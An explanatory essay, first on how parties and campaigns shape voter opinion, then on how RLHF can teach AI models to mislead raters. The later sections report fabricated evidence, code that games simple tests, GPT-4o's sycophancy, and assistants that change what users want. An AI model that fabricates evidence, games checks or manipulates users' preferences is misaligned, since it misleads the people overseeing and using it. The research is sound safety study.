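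In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied election results from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, as Shapiro and colleagues did for groceries. They found that advertising won votes, mainly by persuading people rather than by bringing a party's own supporters to the polls. The effects were much larger in races for offices such as state treasurer than in presidential races.

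This partly qualifies the claim that persuasion in general elections is zero, since down-ballot races have party labels too. But the pattern across offices supports Kalla and Broockman's reasoning. By November, most voters have heard a great deal about the presidential candidates, but many could not name a candidate for state treasurer, so an advertisement in that race can tell them more.

### When a party reverses its position

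Researchers who want to know whether parties change their supporters' policy opinions have to survey people before a party changes its position. This is hard because parties rarely change position suddenly and don't warn pollsters when they will. Rune Slothuus, a Danish political scientist, guessed that the deficits left by the 2008 financial crisis would force parties to propose welfare cuts, so he asked a panel of citizens about various possible cuts before any party had suggested them.

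Two of his guesses came true. Denmark's center-right government, led by the Liberal Party, cut the maximum period of unemployment benefit from four years to two, with the support of the Danish People's Party. Then, in his New Year's speech for 2011, the Liberal prime minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen proposed abolishing a popular early retirement scheme. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard 2021) uses the panel's five rounds of interviews to follow the same people through these reversals.

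*When parties change their position, voters follow*, an article from Aarhus BSS at Slothuus and Bisgaard's university, reports the shifts on a scale from 0 to 1. Among voters of the two parties, support rose from 0.57 to 0.71 for the shorter benefit period and from 0.69 to 0.87 for abolishing early retirement. Voters of other parties did not change their views. According to Slothuus and Bisgaard, some supporters went from opposing the cuts to favoring them, so the parties did more than strengthen the views of people who already partly agreed.

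The study isn't randomized, but it rules out several other explanations. Because the researchers interviewed the same people each time, the rise can't come from opponents of the cuts leaving the party. In one of the two cases, the interviews before and after were less than two months apart. News about the deficit also reached other parties' voters, but only those whose own party had changed its position changed their minds. Trust in the party must therefore have made a difference, even if its arguments also had some effect. Slothuus thinks voters mostly learn from their parties rather than follow them blindly. If so, voters' beliefs changed more than their wants did, but the surveys can't separate the two.

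By the measure used for bicycles, about a fifth of the support these voters expressed after the reversal was new. The share the party itself produced could be higher or lower, depending on what voters would have thought if their party had never taken a position. Before the reversal, the Liberal Party had presumably been holding down support for the cuts among its own voters. The earlier level of 0.57 was therefore partly the party's doing too, and the rise measures the difference between support under one party cue and support under the opposite cue.

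A shift among a party's supporters also produces a smaller shift in national opinion. Suppose a party has 40% of the voters, and 15% of its supporters switch from opposing a cut to supporting it. National support for the cut rises by six points, for example from 47% to 53%, so the party has created a majority without persuading anyone else. *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, an earlier analysis of the Danish events by Slothuus and Petersen, found that the events left opinion more divided along party lines.

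### Supporters with money at stake

Most welfare reforms directly affect only a minority, so most of a party's supporters lose little by following it on them. *Party over Pocketbook* (Slothuus and Bisgaard 2021) examines a harder test of party influence, a 2018 Danish pay dispute. Unions for public employees threatened to strike over pay and working conditions, and the association of local governments responded by announcing a lockout of 250,000 workers. The next day, the association's chairmanship passed on schedule from a Liberal mayor to a Social Democratic one. Researchers could therefore truthfully tell some people that a Liberal was behind the employers' position and others that a Social Democrat was.

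They surveyed public employees who supported one of these parties or its allies, at the height of the dispute. About three quarters said they were following the negotiations closely, and 58% expected the result to affect their finances. Some respondents read four questions about the unions' demands that didn't mention parties, while others read that the Social Democrats, or the Liberals, sided with the employers. Information that tells supporters where their party stands is called a party cue.

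With no cue, Social Democratic public employees scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 meant full support for the unions. When they read that their own party backed the employers, they scored 0.72. When they read that the Liberals did, they scored 0.84, a small move away from the rival party's position. The difference between the two cues was 0.13 after rounding. Among Liberal voters the difference was 0.05, and their scores after a cue from their own party were not clearly distinguishable from their scores with no cue.

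For comparison, Slothuus and Bisgaard cite a study by Scott Clifford, Thomas Leeper and Carlisle Rainey that covered 48 policy issues. Learning a party's position made its supporters about 8 points more likely to agree with it, but only about 3 points more likely on issues where most people already knew the position. Newspapers had covered the Danish dispute heavily, so an effect of 9 or 13 points is large. The effect was virtually the same among employees who expected to gain or lose money.

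Among Social Democrats who read the Liberal cue, 32% gave the unions the strongest or nearly the strongest possible support on every question, compared with 9% of those who read their own party's cue. The party's cue led its supporters to ask for less, but hardly any of them crossed the middle of the scale to side with the employers against their own pay.

### The Finnish reforms

In December 2020, Finland's center-left government decided to abolish the "retirement tube", which let older workers who lost their jobs draw earnings-related benefits until they reached retirement age. Most of its own voters opposed this. Days earlier, parliament had extended compulsory schooling from 16 to 18, which most of those voters favored. A September survey happened to ask about both ideas, and the researchers surveyed the same people again in February.

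Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2023), in *Putting partisan influence into political context*, report that 20.8% of government voters went from opposing the abolition to supporting it, and 3.8% went the other way. Opposition voters moved more evenly, with 13.3% coming to support the abolition and 7.4% turning against it. More than 70% of government voters had opposed the abolition beforehand, so roughly half still did afterwards. On the abolition, voters who felt close to their party moved about twice as far as those who did not. On the schooling reform, less attached voters moved further, perhaps because committed supporters had known and shared the party's view for years.

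*Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* (Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, 2025) uses the same panel to check whether ideology or self-interest limited how far people's opinions moved. Left-wing government voters moved as much as centrist ones, and so did people aged 55 to 63 who were still working, whom the cut could affect directly. This looks like a stronger result than the Danish pay dispute, but a 58-year-old worker who doesn't expect to lose his job may hardly notice the loss, while a nurse in the middle of a lockout knows what is at stake.

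The Finnish figures are less reliable than the Danish ones for two reasons. Only one survey was done before the reform, so the data can't show whether government and opposition voters were already drifting apart. The February questionnaire also told people that parliament had approved the reforms, and some may have become more favourable to the abolition because it was settled. That could explain why opposition voters moved too, although the National Coalition, the main right-wing opposition party, supported the abolition and may have influenced its own voters.

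### Why loyal voters are hard to win and easy to lead

The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found the same direction of influence in campaigns. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), he used repeated surveys of the same voters, taken as an issue became prominent. In the 2000 presidential race, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their contributions to Social Security, the American public pension, and Al Gore opposed the idea. Lenz found that people who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the position of the one they already preferred. He found little sign that people who liked the proposal moved toward Bush as they heard more about it, which would be expected if voters chose candidates for their policies. He did find that voters judge politicians on their performance, for instance on the economy.

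The small effects of campaigns are compatible with the large effects of party cues because the two kinds of study address different questions. Experiments on campaign contact test whether a stranger at the door can get people to vote against the party they usually support, and in the last weeks before an election such contact persuades almost nobody. Studies of party cues test whether a party people already trust can change their view of a particular policy. Kalla and Broockman also note that opinions on issues seem to behave differently from choices between candidates.

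Party loyalty explains why voters are unmoved by the other side's canvassers but receptive to their own side's announcements. Nemčok and colleagues argue that most people find it much easier to revise an opinion on one policy than to give up an attachment that is part of who they are. A voter who disagrees with her party about unemployment benefits therefore usually changes her opinion about benefits. Among the Finns who answered both surveys, 30 moved from the government parties to the opposition and 15 moved the other way, while 111 of those who stayed with the government parties went from opposing the abolition to supporting it.

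Kalla and Broockman's near-zero average effect is weak evidence against Schumpeter, because they measured whom people vote for and he was writing mainly about what people want done. It is better evidence against the cruder fear that whoever spends most on persuasion can buy an election.

Parties' influence on opinion also matters for the argument that elections keep parties responsive. A government that cuts a popular benefit should lose votes from people who wanted to keep it, but if a sixth of its voters come to approve of the cut, it risks losing fewer votes. Nemčok and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why large cross-country comparisons find no general electoral penalty for welfare cuts, although they could not observe how their respondents voted in the next election. Parties do lose votes over cuts in some cases, particularly when they present themselves as defenders of the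 welfare state and when voters can easily see who made the cuts.

### Parties also follow opinion

Voters also influence parties. Before Finland's 2019 election, the leaders of almost all the parliamentary parties promised to keep the retirement tube, even though politicians had been discussing abolishing it for more than two decades. The most likely reason is that they feared their voters. Parties may be able to change their supporters' minds once they act, but leaders can't be sure of that in advance.

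Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared changes in American public opinion with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. In a 1983 article they reported that opinion and policy usually moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and people cared about the issue. They concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion. But politicians argue for a policy long before they enact it, so even when opinion changes first, a party's campaign may have caused the change. The political scientist James Druckman, whom Slothuus and Bisgaard quote, warns that "elected party elites may instill the very opinions to which they respond".

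In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals, shortly before the state legislature voted on them. They sent half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. Because the half was chosen at random, the survey results must have caused the difference. The legislators apparently wanted to follow opinion but had not known what it was.

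That experiment shows politicians responding to existing opinion, and the Danish panel shows opinion responding to politicians, so each can influence the other several times on a single issue. A party that reads its supporters' views, adopts a version of them and then strengthens those views by announcing its position would look responsive in Butler and Nickerson's data and influential in Slothuus and Bisgaard's. The size of its following limits the party's influence. Danish voters of other parties kept their opinions, so a party that also needs their votes cannot win them by announcing a position.

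## AI outputs that mislead the people who rate them

AI training can raise approval without changing anyone's standards. A person who rates a chatbot's answers may want correct ones throughout training and reject every error they notice, but if training makes errors harder to notice, they will approve more wrong answers. By contrast, a party that persuades its supporters to back a benefit cut changes what they think the government should do.

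Shoppers who want a sweet apple often choose a red one, because they can't taste apples in the shop and red ones are usually riper. If growers keep planting whatever sells, apples will get redder without necessarily getting sweeter. Shoppers will still want sweet apples, but color will no longer help them find one.

### What raters reward

In late 2023, 1,396 crowdworkers rated how much they cared about various qualities in a chatbot's answers, then had several conversations with chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed the scores for 29,347 answers from 21 models. Participants had rated helpfulness and factual accuracy highest, at nearly 90 out of 100 each. But their scores tracked an answer's length, formatting and refusal language, which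 the survey had not asked about, at least as closely as they tracked text measures designed to capture the qualities people said they wanted.

The participants were sincere, and those who cared more about a quality did favor models that other participants perceived as strong on it. But readers can't see accuracy directly and have to infer it from what is on the screen. Longer answers often contain more, so the data can't show that they won because of their length. The liking for length was also not universal, and people whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores.

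Other researchers have found the same kind of bias. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of earlier work, people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so training on their ratings teaches a model to assert things it has no good grounds for. The paper offers no measurements, but the finding on assertive answers supports its premise about raters.

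Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what users believe at the expense of the truth. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review the research on it in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models tend to be more sycophantic. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and identified a likely source in existing preference data, where answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

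Some ratings hardly express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in the same crowdworker data received scores across the entire scale. People asked to rate a routine greeting may give it a number without having an opinion of it.

### From raters' habits to the model's behavior

Random errors of that sort do limited damage because they tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of ratings, but a habit that most raters share will skew the results however many ratings a developer collects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could create such habits. For instance, raters who spend weeks reading distressing material might come to favor soothing answers. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no data on it yet.

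The reward model is trained only on texts and raters' choices between them. If raters choose longer answers more often, it will score length highly, whether raters like length itself or the extra information that usually comes with it. The language model can then raise its score by adding words without adding information.

Itai Shapira and colleagues have worked out when a liking for agreement makes a model more sycophantic. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize the result, what matters is whether the starting model's agreeable answers score higher, on average, than its other answers. For the InstructGPT objective, and for training that moves the model only a little, the share of agreeable answers changes by roughly

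p(1 − p) · g / β

where p is the share before training, g is the average lead that the reward model gives agreeable answers, and β is the strength of the brake. Suppose users often state a mistaken opinion, and the starting model goes along with them 40% of the time. If g is 0.1 and β is 0.2, training raises the 40% to about 52%. Yet a lead of 0.1 means that raters chose the agreeable answer only 52.5% of the time, a preference so slight that nobody looking through the ratings would notice it.

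The lead can also be negative. If raters catch the mistakes and penalize them more than they reward the agreement, the same training makes the model less agreeable. The effect of training therefore depends largely on how well raters catch mistakes, and on whether training makes mistakes harder to catch.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three scores an answer can receive. The true score records whether the answer is correct. The human score records whether one person with limited time judges it correct. The training score is an automatic stand-in for the human score, such as a reward model's score.

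A model can exploit the training score without fooling anybody. In an earlier study by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, a model trained on upvotes from the website Stack Exchange produced long answers of lower quality, but readers can notice padding and reject it. Wen and colleagues asked whether a model trained only to raise the training score would also get better at fooling people.

The experiments used two small models with 7 billion parameters each. One, a version of Llama 2, answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other, DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both models first learned to imitate good examples and then went through reinforcement learning, as InstructGPT had.

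For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model for the programs, so it watched how people check programs and found that they typically ran two or three simple tests. It therefore rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. The results of this rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among the human verdicts themselves.

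The team then hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to the questions. They had three minutes for each and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science and electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew which answers came from the trained model. A correct verdict on a question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, which gave evaluators good reason to judge accurately.

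Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved of the answers more often and accepted many more of the wrong ones. In the table, the false positive rate is the percentage of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval (points) | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
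| Questions, model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators approved 41 of every 100 wrong answers before training and 65 after it. Training therefore produced 24 of the 65 approvals, a self-produced share of about 37%. The share is about 33% in the second row and 38% in the third. These figures cover only wrong answers and only the effect of reinforcement learning. The starting model had also learned to argue for its answers, so its arguments must have persuaded some of the evaluators who gave the first 41 approvals.

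With the first of the two reward models, the evaluators' overall error rate on questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. They were choosing between two answers, so random guessing would have given an error rate of about 50%.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators also kept trying. On the questions, they used all three minutes for both models. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. The trained model's answers were harder to judge, but the evaluators hadn't changed, since the same pool of people judged both models. Wen and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate.

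### How the trained models fooled people

On the questions, both the starting model and the trained one invented evidence and picked convenient quotations. The starting model did this badly, often choosing irrelevant quotations and sometimes switching from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model kept to one side and made up more convincing evidence. In one case it invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

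The programming model persuaded evaluators without rhetoric, by learning to write programs that passed the simple tests they wrote. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's faulty programs were also more tangled, with fewer helper functions, the small named parts that make code easier to follow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on testing instead, and the trained model was good at passing their tests.

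Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true score, rewarding an answer only if it was correct, and had people judge 160 of the original 250 items. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives rose far less than in the original training. On the questions, this training rewarded the right choice but not a good explanation, so evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. On the programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better. This is the best evidence that the flawed score caused evaluators to be misled, since a similar training procedure with an accurate score misled them much less.

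Inspecting a model's internal activity does not always reveal misleading answers. Researchers at Anthropic built a detector, called a probe, that reads this activity. It almost perfectly identified the faulty programs of a model deliberately trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, it did little better than guessing. Reading a sample of the answers is not a reliable safeguard either, because the same arguments can fool developers too.

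### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. During training on the questions, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The code also left the passage out of the reward model's input entirely.

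The language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training could only make the arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. When they used Llama 3.1 with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near that level but, unlike in the original setup, did not fall as the reward rose.

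Chandna and colleagues also publish a reply from Wen's team, which argues that popular training software often cuts long inputs short and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories face the same limits. The team also says it withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters have no time to check a long article against every answer. This second argument is the stronger one, although the original paper didn't mention the choice. The evaluators could see the whole passage, but they had only three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed.

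Paid raters at AI companies also work under time limits. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report on the contractors who rate answers for Google. One rater's time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words, and sometimes more. That is more time per word than three minutes for 5,000 tokens, but checking facts takes far longer than reading. Real raters probably have more information than the original reward model, which had no passage, and less than the repaired one, which had all of it. How much RLHF misleads people in practice depends largely on which of the two models' situations is closer to that of real raters.

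The repair doesn't show whether evaluators would catch the wrong answers that remain, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators. A model can become right more often and also more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the repaired training and 70.2% after it, as in the original experiment. Of 100 answers, 51 would be wrong before training and 28 after it, so evaluators would accept about 24 wrong answers before and about 20 after. They would accept fewer wrong answers overall but be much less likely to catch any particular one.

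Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, and their criticism weakens the programming result less. The original study's code cut about a third of the programming problems short and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect. The programming result, which used ten evaluators and two simple tests, is therefore the most reliable part of the original study.

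They accept that optimizing for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and they think this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they question how strong the incentive is in ordinary training on paid raters' judgments.

Newer evidence supports the idea that training on ratings gives models an incentive to mislead raters, but it doesn't establish how strong that incentive is. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared evaluators' satisfaction with models before and after RLHF, and how often the models used four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and paltering, which is using true statements to create a false impression. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating of 5, a 48% increase, and all four kinds of misleading language became more common. However, the paper counts misleading phrases,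 and readers may see through some of them. Measuring how often people are actually misled would require repeating Wen's test, in which people judge answers whose correctness is known, on a current model with realistic time limits.

### OpenAI's flattering update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 involved a much stronger model and came from ordinary product improvements. OpenAI had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and tried to make better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company thinks the clicks probably amplified the update's sycophancy, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. It has also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

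OpenAI's checks before launch were poorly suited to catching the model's sycophancy. One was an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. But the new version had just been trained on those clicks, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained to improve. OpenAI had no prerelease test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its expert testers, the most independent source it had, were mainly worried about the model's tone and style.

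Within two days of the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, partly from users' feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, then restored the older version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Users' reactions over a few days gave OpenAI reason to reverse what the clicks had rewarded.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when its metrics look good. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it collects feedback. This should help where users eventually discover that an answer was bad, as a programmer does when the code crashes. It will help less with praise for someone's poems, because the poet may never find out that the praise was undeserved.

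OpenAI has also said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is plausible, because people rarely complain about an answer that served them well. But someone misled by an answer can still give it a thumbs-up, so user feedback may be more reliable for finding bad answers than for choosing between answers people like.

Training on user feedback differs from Wen's training in who rates the answers. Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions and lose money or work if they judge badly, while users judge answers about their own plans, opinions and writing and lose nothing by rating carelessly. Flattery therefore has more opportunity to sway users' ratings. One of the three critics of Wen's experiment has also studied the danger of optimizing for user feedback. Researchers have mostly examined this danger with simulated users.

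### Labels that models write

Developers can avoid tired or flattered raters by having language models do the rating. The survey by Zhong and colleagues traces the method to a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a reward model on a language model's judgments of which answers were less harmful and people's judgments of which were more helpful. In a later variant, an existing language model scores the answers directly during training, so no separate reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on.

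*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that builds reward models, gave language models the guidelines its team had written for human annotators, along with up to eight example comparisons, and had them label further pairs of answers. It used at least 16 models, from small open ones to systems that could search the web. The team first deleted the sentences in the guidelines that mentioned the use of language models.

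Models also write some of the answers that other models learn from. OpenAI says that the first stage of training after its basic model is complete uses ideal responses written by people or existing models. The practice is clearly no longer unusual, but it is hard to say how common it is across the industry because developers rarely publish what proportion of their labels or training answers comes from models.

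A model can read a 5,000-token passage in seconds, so it isn't under the time pressure that made Wen's evaluators easy to mislead. But Chen and colleagues cite several studies which find that automatic judges favor longer answers and share several biases with human judges. One would expect this if the automatic judges learned from human ratings, in which case replacing people with models removes the fatigue but not the preference for length.

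Using a model to write the labels also makes the self-produced share harder to apply, because there is no person to influence. A developer that uses its own model as the judge is training the system on labels produced entirely by that system. The judge's agreement with human ratings shows only that it copies them well, including their mistakes. It is more useful to compare its labels with a check that neither raters nor models can sway, such as a complete set of tests for a program.

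### Raters who ask a chatbot

Developers who pay for human ratings sometimes receive a model's ratings instead. To prevent this, Wen's team disabled copying on its programming pages so that evaluators couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT, and during a trial round it dismissed people whose verdicts read as if ChatGPT had written them.

Estimates of how often online workers use chatbots vary widely. In 2023, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL asked workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to summarize medical texts. According to The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources*, workers used AI to write between 33% and 46% of the summaries. The task was well suited to chatbots because its instructions read much like a chatbot prompt.

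*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a much lower figure from Prolific, another crowdsourcing site. Its researchers recorded the keystrokes of 928 participants between May and July 2025 and checked whether they could have typed the answers they submitted. About 9% had apparently pasted text from a chatbot or some other source, despite measures to deter them. That is probably an underestimate, because the method would miss anyone who read a chatbot's answer and typed it out. When other researchers asked Prolific participants directly, 34% said they used language models for open-ended questions.

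Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The proportion was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests some of the less experienced researchers had missed it. These figures count researchers who had seen at least one case, so they don't show what proportion of workers use language models. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

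These studies all concern written answers, but most ratings for AI training only require clicking on the better of two answers. People have less reason to use a chatbot when they don't have to write anything, but they can still paste in both answers and ask which is better. The developers' own contractors may also behave differently from workers on open crowdsourcing sites. Still, 58 of the 100 experienced researchers had used crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs, and 38 had used them to train machine learning models.

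AI use is also harder to detect in a click than in a paragraph. Among the researchers who had noticed AI use, the two most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. A click has no writing style, and a rater who clicks quickly may have asked a chatbot or may not have read the answers. Testing raters' accuracy may not help either, because in the keystroke study the people who apparently outsourced their answers outperformed the others. A company that keeps its highest-scoring raters might therefore keep those who rely on chatbots.

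Raters who delegate their judgments to chatbots could change what a reward model learns. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short. Suppose also that raters who judge for themselves pick the long one 55% of the time, while chatbots pick it 80% of the time. If nobody delegates, the reward model learns to score the long answer higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If 9% of raters delegate, as in the keystroke study, the long answer is picked about 57% of the time and the gap grows to 0.29. If 40% delegate, in line with the estimates from 2023, it is picked 65% of the time and the gap is 0.62, about three times what it would be if all raters judged for themselves.

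## AI systems rewarded for changing what people want

In the study by Wen and colleagues, training made wrong answers harder to spot, but the people judging them still wanted correct ones. A chatbot that advises the same person every day for a year might also change what that person wants. If its developer trains it to earn approval over the whole year, it could score higher by making the person easier to please.

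Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But its developer trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her and goes along with her eating fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome might have horrified her when she made the original request.

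### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the AI, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function vary with the person. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

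⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects how they score events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score the person gives in cognitive state θ when action a takes the world from s to s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each action can therefore change how the person scores the next one.

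An event can also be scored by how the person judges it at another time or in another state of mind. A sober man, for example, may have a firm opinion about whether a friend should hand him his car keys when he is drunk.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's cognitive state combines wants, beliefs and the ability to judge quality, so the model alone can't distinguish someone who has learned a new fact from someone who has acquired a new taste. Carroll and colleagues accept this because current methods of learning from human feedback can't separate the three either. For instance, someone who infers preferences from clicks may conclude that people prefer clickbait.

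Their main example concerns Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him some, which turns him into a believer or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Bob the believer scores being shown them at 100. Suppose the developer trains the AI to maximize approval as Bob gives it, which means maximizing the sum

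R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

over H steps. Here θ₀ is Bob's cognitive state at the first step, θ₁ his state at the second, and H is the horizon, the number of steps whose scores count.

Ordinary Bob judges the first act of influence and scores it −100, but each later act scores 100. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. The best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is therefore to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The system's influence produces all of his later approval, since ordinary Bob would have scored the same material at −100.

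One fix is to score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. The AI then leaves ordinary Bob alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer records his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he returned to his ordinary self, the AI would turn him into a believer again, against the wishes he has by then. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Recording his preferences again every few months might not help, because if the AI has kept him a believer, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

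### Why the scores cannot settle whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues call Bob's case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every version of him that could come about. Ordinary Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while Bob the believer wants it to always show them, even if he stops believing.

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. In this state, she scores a nudge at −100. Once a nudge has energized her, she scores nudges at 100 and would want them even on days when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule that uses only the scores has to treat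 them alike.

A defender of scoring at the time might accept the result for Bob, because if believing really makes each step worth 100 to him, he is better off as a believer. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up a person's scores over time and compare the scores of different versions of the person, an assumption philosophers dispute. Each version could also exaggerate its scores. If ordinary Bob knew how the sum would come out, he could change his score from −100 to −1,000. Bob the believer could then raise his own score, and neither would have a reason to stop.

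Treating Bob's frame of mind as part of the state of the world, with one reward function that depends on it, doesn't solve the problem either. Somebody still has to decide which version of Bob's preferences to use when scoring each step. The most natural choice is the preferences he has at that step, but that is the rule that leads the AI to change them. Economists face the same decision about whether to judge advertising by people's tastes before or after it.

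### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count. They test the rules on several examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that example, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet but isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. The table gives the best policy under each rule for Derek and for Bob, who starts as his ordinary self and has a long interaction with the AI.

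| Rule | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Convert him | Push him toward poetry until the last step |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the current step only | Leave him alone | Push him toward poetry |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Leave him alone | Push him toward poetry |
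| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him toward poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer chooses | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how the person develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

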